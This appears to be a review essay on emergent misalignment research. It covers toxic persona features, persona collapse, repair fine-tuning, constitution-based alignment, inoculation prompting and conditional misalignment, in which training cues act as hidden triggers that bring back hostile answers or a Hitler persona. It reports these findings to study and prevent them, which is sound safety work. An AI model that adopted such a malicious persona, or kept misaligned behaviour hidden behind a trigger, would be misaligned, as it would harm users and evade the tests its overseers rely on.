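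Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Steering towards this "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open models, where steering a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned.

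Nadaf found the persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B, already trained as an assistant, before doing any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the prompt's description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged this difference over the tokens of each response, then found the four directions that best captured these averages in each of four domains, including code and medicine. The directions from different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

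To remove the directions, Nadaf changed the activations h at every step of fine-tuning:

h → h − VVᵀh

Removing the persona directions, which are the columns of V, prevents the model from representing anything along them. Ordinary training on bad advice produced 27.7% misaligned answers, compared with 0.0% when the persona directions were removed and 27.5% when random directions were removed instead. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

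The second result is good evidence that these directions are enough to produce a hostile character. The first is harder to interpret, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that hasn't learned the narrow behaviour can't generalise from it, so the experiment may have prevented the learning rather than the generalisation. Nadaf acknowledges that removing the directions may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all.

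The importance of intent is also less clear in this model. When Nadaf fine-tuned it on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version of the code. The original finding was the reverse, with more misalignment from the ordinary insecure code. Only the first training step showed this expected difference, pushing the model slightly further towards misaligned answers with the ordinary code than with the educational version.

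Two results count against the simpler explanation that narrow training makes the model forget its safety training and drift back towards its pretrained behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how harmless the pretrained and misaligned models' answers were to each question. The average correlation was about 0.3 on their two larger sets of questions, so the pretrained model's behaviour accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's harmlessness. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse and so had little safety training to forget.

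### Does the range of characters shrink?

In the persona explanation, a model has a fixed set of characters, and training changes which one the Assistant resembles. Costa and Vicente propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that harmful training also damages the set itself. They asked models to play 100 people and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each.

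Models gave more extreme answers after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when playing the same person. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by 75% on average, which means repeated answers varied about four times as much. General knowledge hardly changed, so the models hadn't simply become less capable. In one Qwen model, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer directions after training.

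However, consistency also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general. The extreme answers may also come from an Assistant that has become a sarcastic or hostile character and plays other people as caricatures, even though it could still play them well. The loss of directions inside the model is better evidence of real damage, but Costa and Vicente measured it in only one model family.

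If the damage is real, making the old Assistant more probable would restore good behaviour but not necessarily the model's ability to portray a cautious doctor and a cautious lawyer as different people. Giving the model the questionnaire again after realignment would show whether that ability had returned.

### Bringing the good character back

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment in the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on secure code. After only about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training for the same number of steps on correct health advice instead, a different subject from the original training, lowered the score to 0.5%.

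*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) tested 12 kinds of harmful training data with 12 kinds of repair data. Misalignment was low after most repairs, even when the repair data had little to do with the original harm. Like the quick recovery of refusals, this suggests the model still had the better behaviour available, whether from pretraining or from its training as an assistant.

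On a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that the repair was incomplete, with some bad behaviours still not back to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may therefore suppress the broad change while leaving the narrow habit that caused it.

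Some repairs may work by restoring a damaged ability. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), every harmful dataset made the models worse at recognising their own writing, and training them to recognise it again reduced misalignment. Training on another ability reduced misalignment only where the harmful data had weakened that ability. These results fit Costa and Vicente's view better than the idea that repair only selects a different character.

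Rao and colleagues alternated between training a model on good and bad financial advice to test whether repairing its misalignment lasts. The misaligned model recovered within about 40 examples of good advice, then seemed immune to further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again. The apparent immunity had come from the difference in length, and the quick repair gave no lasting protection.

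### From one kind of refusal to general good conduct

If training a model on bad advice about one subject can make it worse in general, training it on good answers about one kind of harm might make it better in general. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they had trained for helpfulness but not for safety. The model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 HarmBench requests.

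The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half answers to harmful requests. In the narrow versions, the harmful requests were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The researchers screened the harassment examples for anything about chemical or biological harm, and the illegal-acts examples for misinformation, so they could test each model on a category missing from its training.

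A much larger model rewrote the answers to harmful requests according to one of four constitutions:

- The consequentialist constitution judges actions by their outcomes.
- The deontological one emphasises duties and forbids using people merely as means.
- The virtue constitution emphasises qualities such as honesty and justice.
- The subordinate one tells the model to accept its assigned role and defer to human authority.

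The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. The last two columns cover the categories removed from training, where the original model's rates were 97.6% and 90.7%.

| Constitution | All harms, varied training | All harms, harassment only | All harms, illegal acts only | Chemical and biological, harassment only | Misinformation, illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
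| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 44.3% | 28.9% |

Every narrow model improved greatly, including on the missing category, but the amount of improvement depended on the training category. Training on illegal acts worked nearly as well as training on varied harms, perhaps because many kinds of harm are illegal. Models trained on harassment still answered about a third to nearly half of the chemical and biological requests, which were less like their training examples.

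The best constitution also depended on the training. The virtue constitution led to the fewest harmful answers after varied training, but the consequentialist one did after training on harassment alone. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how well a set of principles works in new situations as well as familiar ones. The subordinate constitution did worst or tied for worst in every column, which is weak evidence against treating obedience as a substitute for judgement.

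The models may have learned only to refuse anything that sounds harmful. To test whether they had acquired a character, the researchers asked whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. The table gives results for two of the models trained only on harassment.

| Model | Agrees with utilitarian statements | Agrees with deontological statements |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 61% | 63% |
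| Consequentialist | 84% | 32% |
| Deontological | 35% | 96% |

A general habit of refusing can't explain this difference, since the two models learned to refuse the same requests. The difference could still be only in vocabulary, because the consequentialist model often explained its views "from a consequentialist perspective", a phrase it may have picked up from the rewritten answers. Asking the models to make decisions in new situations, with no mention of ethics, would be a better test of character. The results for the other two constitutions were less clear. The original model already agreed with 93% of the virtue statements, and the subordinate model with varied training hedged so much that it rarely agreed with anything.

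The study supports only part of the case for eliciting safety. The training covered a small range of harms, and its effects extended well beyond them, as the persona selection model predicts. But the larger model had given each copy 500 answers with reasons. The safety test also included only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how often the models refused harmless ones.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

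Sometimes a developer wants a model to learn from data that contains an unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that asking for the trait during training helps keep the model from learning it. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. The researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, then removed it for testing. The model still often used capitals, but it almost always answered in English.

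The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on odd tastes in art and music, each time with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, these models were much less misaligned than models trained on the same data without it. A similar-looking instruction that didn't describe the bad behaviour did not have this effect.

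Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training on them changes the model's general behaviour less. A calculation using Bayes' rule and invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. Without an instruction, a malicious Assistant writes insecure code half the time and an ordinary one 1% of the time, so a single insecure example raises the probability of a malicious Assistant to 34%. If an instruction asks for insecure code, the malicious Assistant might write it 90% of the time and the ordinary one 80%. The same example then raises the probability only to 1.1%.

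This also explains why the educational version of the insecure code did so little harm. Anthropic has used inoculation when training its Claude models and reported that it reduced emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning by 75% to 90%.

### When the training prompt becomes a switch

The model could also learn to be malicious only when the instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. They found it after inoculation and two other common remedies, mixing in harmless data and training on harmless data afterwards. They asked the model the same questions with and without features of the harmful training data, such as a request to write the answer as a piece of Python text or a statement that the task was for a class. Neither cue was a harmful request.

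| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in harmless data hid the misalignment but didn't remove it. Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better, and the retrained model gave a misaligned answer only about once in 250 attempts, even with the cue. The educational result was specific to GPT-4.1, as GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

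After inoculation, the instruction used in training can bring back the bad behaviour. This result proves little when the instruction is "You are a malicious, evil assistant", because that might make any model misbehave. But the inoculated models also gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking or honest, while the original model and a model trained on secure code did not.

Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can trigger the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in a particular format. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases. The models had apparently associated the persona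 more with the instruction's wording than with its meaning. The results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a model that had learned an invented word as a marker for bad data. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with a synonym often still brought out misbehaviour.

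The problem is smaller when a model trains on answers close to its own. When given the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers to trivia questions, and 11.6% after training on its own. Including the reasoning behind another model's answers also lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 6.3% to 3.1%. These conditions resemble reinforcement learning, which may be why inoculation worked well for Anthropic.

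Developers can also try to stop the inoculation instruction, or prompts like it, from bringing out the trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) gives the good examples varied prompts, including negated versions of the instruction, so that the model learns which prompts should not bring out the trait. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) puts the instruction back in the prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without it.

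### Could good character be conditional too?

This mechanism could also apply to good behaviour. If all of a model's safety examples are chat requests with obvious harm, it may learn to be careful only in conversations that look like those examples. Dubiński and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's research in which safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tasks where the model acted as an agent.

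Del Pinal and colleagues' models became safer even on subjects missing from training. But the tests were all requests in a chat, so they don't show whether a model that refuses to help with a theft would also refuse to carry one out with tools.

Inoculation also suggests a mistake developers could make when eliciting safety. If a prompt asks for a trait throughout training, the model may not show that trait without the prompt. A model trained on careful answers with a safety instruction still in the prompt could therefore become careless when the instruction is removed. ThinkSafe and OpenAI's deliberative alignment both delete the instruction before training, which should reduce this risk.

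A test for conditional good character would compare the model before and after safety training, with and without features of the training examples. Let h be the rate of harmful answers. The part of the improvement that depends on the cue is:

D = [h_after(no cue) − h_after(cue)] − [h_before(no cue) − h_before(cue)]

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers 92% of the time without a cue and 85% with it, while the trained model gives them 40% of the time without the cue and 5% with it. The cue lowers the rate by 7 percentage points in the original model and 35 in the trained model, so D is 35 − 7 = 28 percentage points. The training has helped in both settings, but much more when the cue is present. We subtract the original model's 7 points because a cue such as a safety reminder can make a model more careful even without the training.

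*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* provides a useful set of test conditions for the reverse problem: no prompt, the original training prompt, paraphrases of it, general instructions, and indirect references to a persona. A test of good character should also include prompts with the opposite meaning, tasks that use tools, and harmless requests.

Testing a model whose bad character has apparently been repaired requires cues from the *harmful* data, and a developer who doesn't know what that data was is unlikely to guess them. Looking inside the model may help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was malicious, although their behavioural test still showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on data with 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers, but only when the prompt contained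 a cue. The feature might therefore reveal a hidden trait before anyone finds the prompt that triggers it. Researchers could test this by measuring the feature in conditionally misaligned models on ordinary prompts and checking whether it predicts which models will misbehave when given the cue.
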